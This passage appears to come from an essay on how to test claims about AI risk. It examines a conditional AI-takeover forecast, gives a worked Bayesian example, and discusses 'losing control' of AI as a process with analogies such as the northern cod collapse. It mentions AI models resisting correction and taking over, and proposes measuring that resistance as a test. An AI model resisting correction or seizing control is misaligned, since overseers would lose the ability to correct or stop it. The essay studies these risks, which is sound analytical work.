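Sentence B also looks like a description, but whether it is true depends on what "control" means and over whom. If it means that nobody can contest what the platforms do, the British order against Google is a counterexample. If it means that many businesses can't reach their customers on acceptable terms without a platform, it is often true. A better sentence would be "Before June 2026, British publishers couldn't opt out of Google's AI summaries without risking their place in search results." This is narrower, but people can check it, and it identifies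 a problem a regulator could fix.

Sentence C is about what will happen if AI replaces most workers, so showing that AI hasn't done so doesn't refute it. The evidence has to come from places where governments depend less on their citizens, such as oil states. Norway has oil wealth and is still a democracy, which is evidence against the claim that such states "will" ignore their citizens. "States would find it easier to ignore citizens" is a more defensible ending.

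Sentence C also shows how much dropping a condition can distort a risk estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 50% chance of replacing most workers by 2050 and that, if it does, states have a 40% chance of no longer answering to citizens. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Reporting 40% without the condition would double the estimated risk.

Sentence D gives a date and a probability, which makes it more useful than most warnings. But it is conditional, so if governments slow AI development, as Christiano hopes, and no takeover follows, that outcome won't test his forecast. Even if development continues at full speed, the absence of a takeover would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because he gave a takeover even odds. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 1%. If no takeover happened, someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should favour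 the sceptic's by about two to one (0.99 against 0.50), which is far from refuting Christiano's. A takeover would be decisive evidence for his forecast, but people might no longer be able to act on it.

The sixth question therefore matters most for sentence D. Waiting until 2029 is a poor way to test that sentence, so the forecaster and the critic should look for an earlier result on which their predictions differ, such as how often next year's models will resist correction in a test that neither of them designed.

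### Processes already under way

The procedure works less well for "We are losing control of AI", because verbs like "lose" describe a process by its end result. Linguists have studied this problem in simpler sentences, such as "Maria was crossing the road". That sentence can be true even if a lorry hit her halfway, so it doesn't imply that she reached the other side. But unlike "Maria was walking on the road", it also suggests that she would have got there if nothing had stopped her.

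"We are losing control" combines a description of what has happened so far with an assumption about what will happen if nobody intervenes. Separating the two helps a little. The description might be that the share of rated chatbot conversations with the potential to disempower users grew between late 2024 and late 2025, as *Who's in Charge?* found. The assumption would be that this trend will continue until people can no longer reverse it. But people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about whether to call the trend "losing control", because they expect it to end differently.

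A process may also have more than one important date. Canadian fleets kept landing large catches of northern cod through much of the 1980s while the stock was in trouble. Smaller catches might have been enough to protect the fish in the early 1980s, but they no longer were by the time most people saw the damage. The government closed the fishery in 1992 and didn't lift the ban until 2024. Similarly, when a company replaces its staff with AI, the lost skills could become hard to recover before most people notice they are gone.

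Some predictions also change what they predict. Nordmann gives the example of Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers used it as a plan, which helped it come true. A forecast of superintelligence can likewise speed up a race between governments, while a warning about AI takeover can persuade people to slow down. In either case, it's hard to tell from the outcome how accurate the forecast was when it was made.
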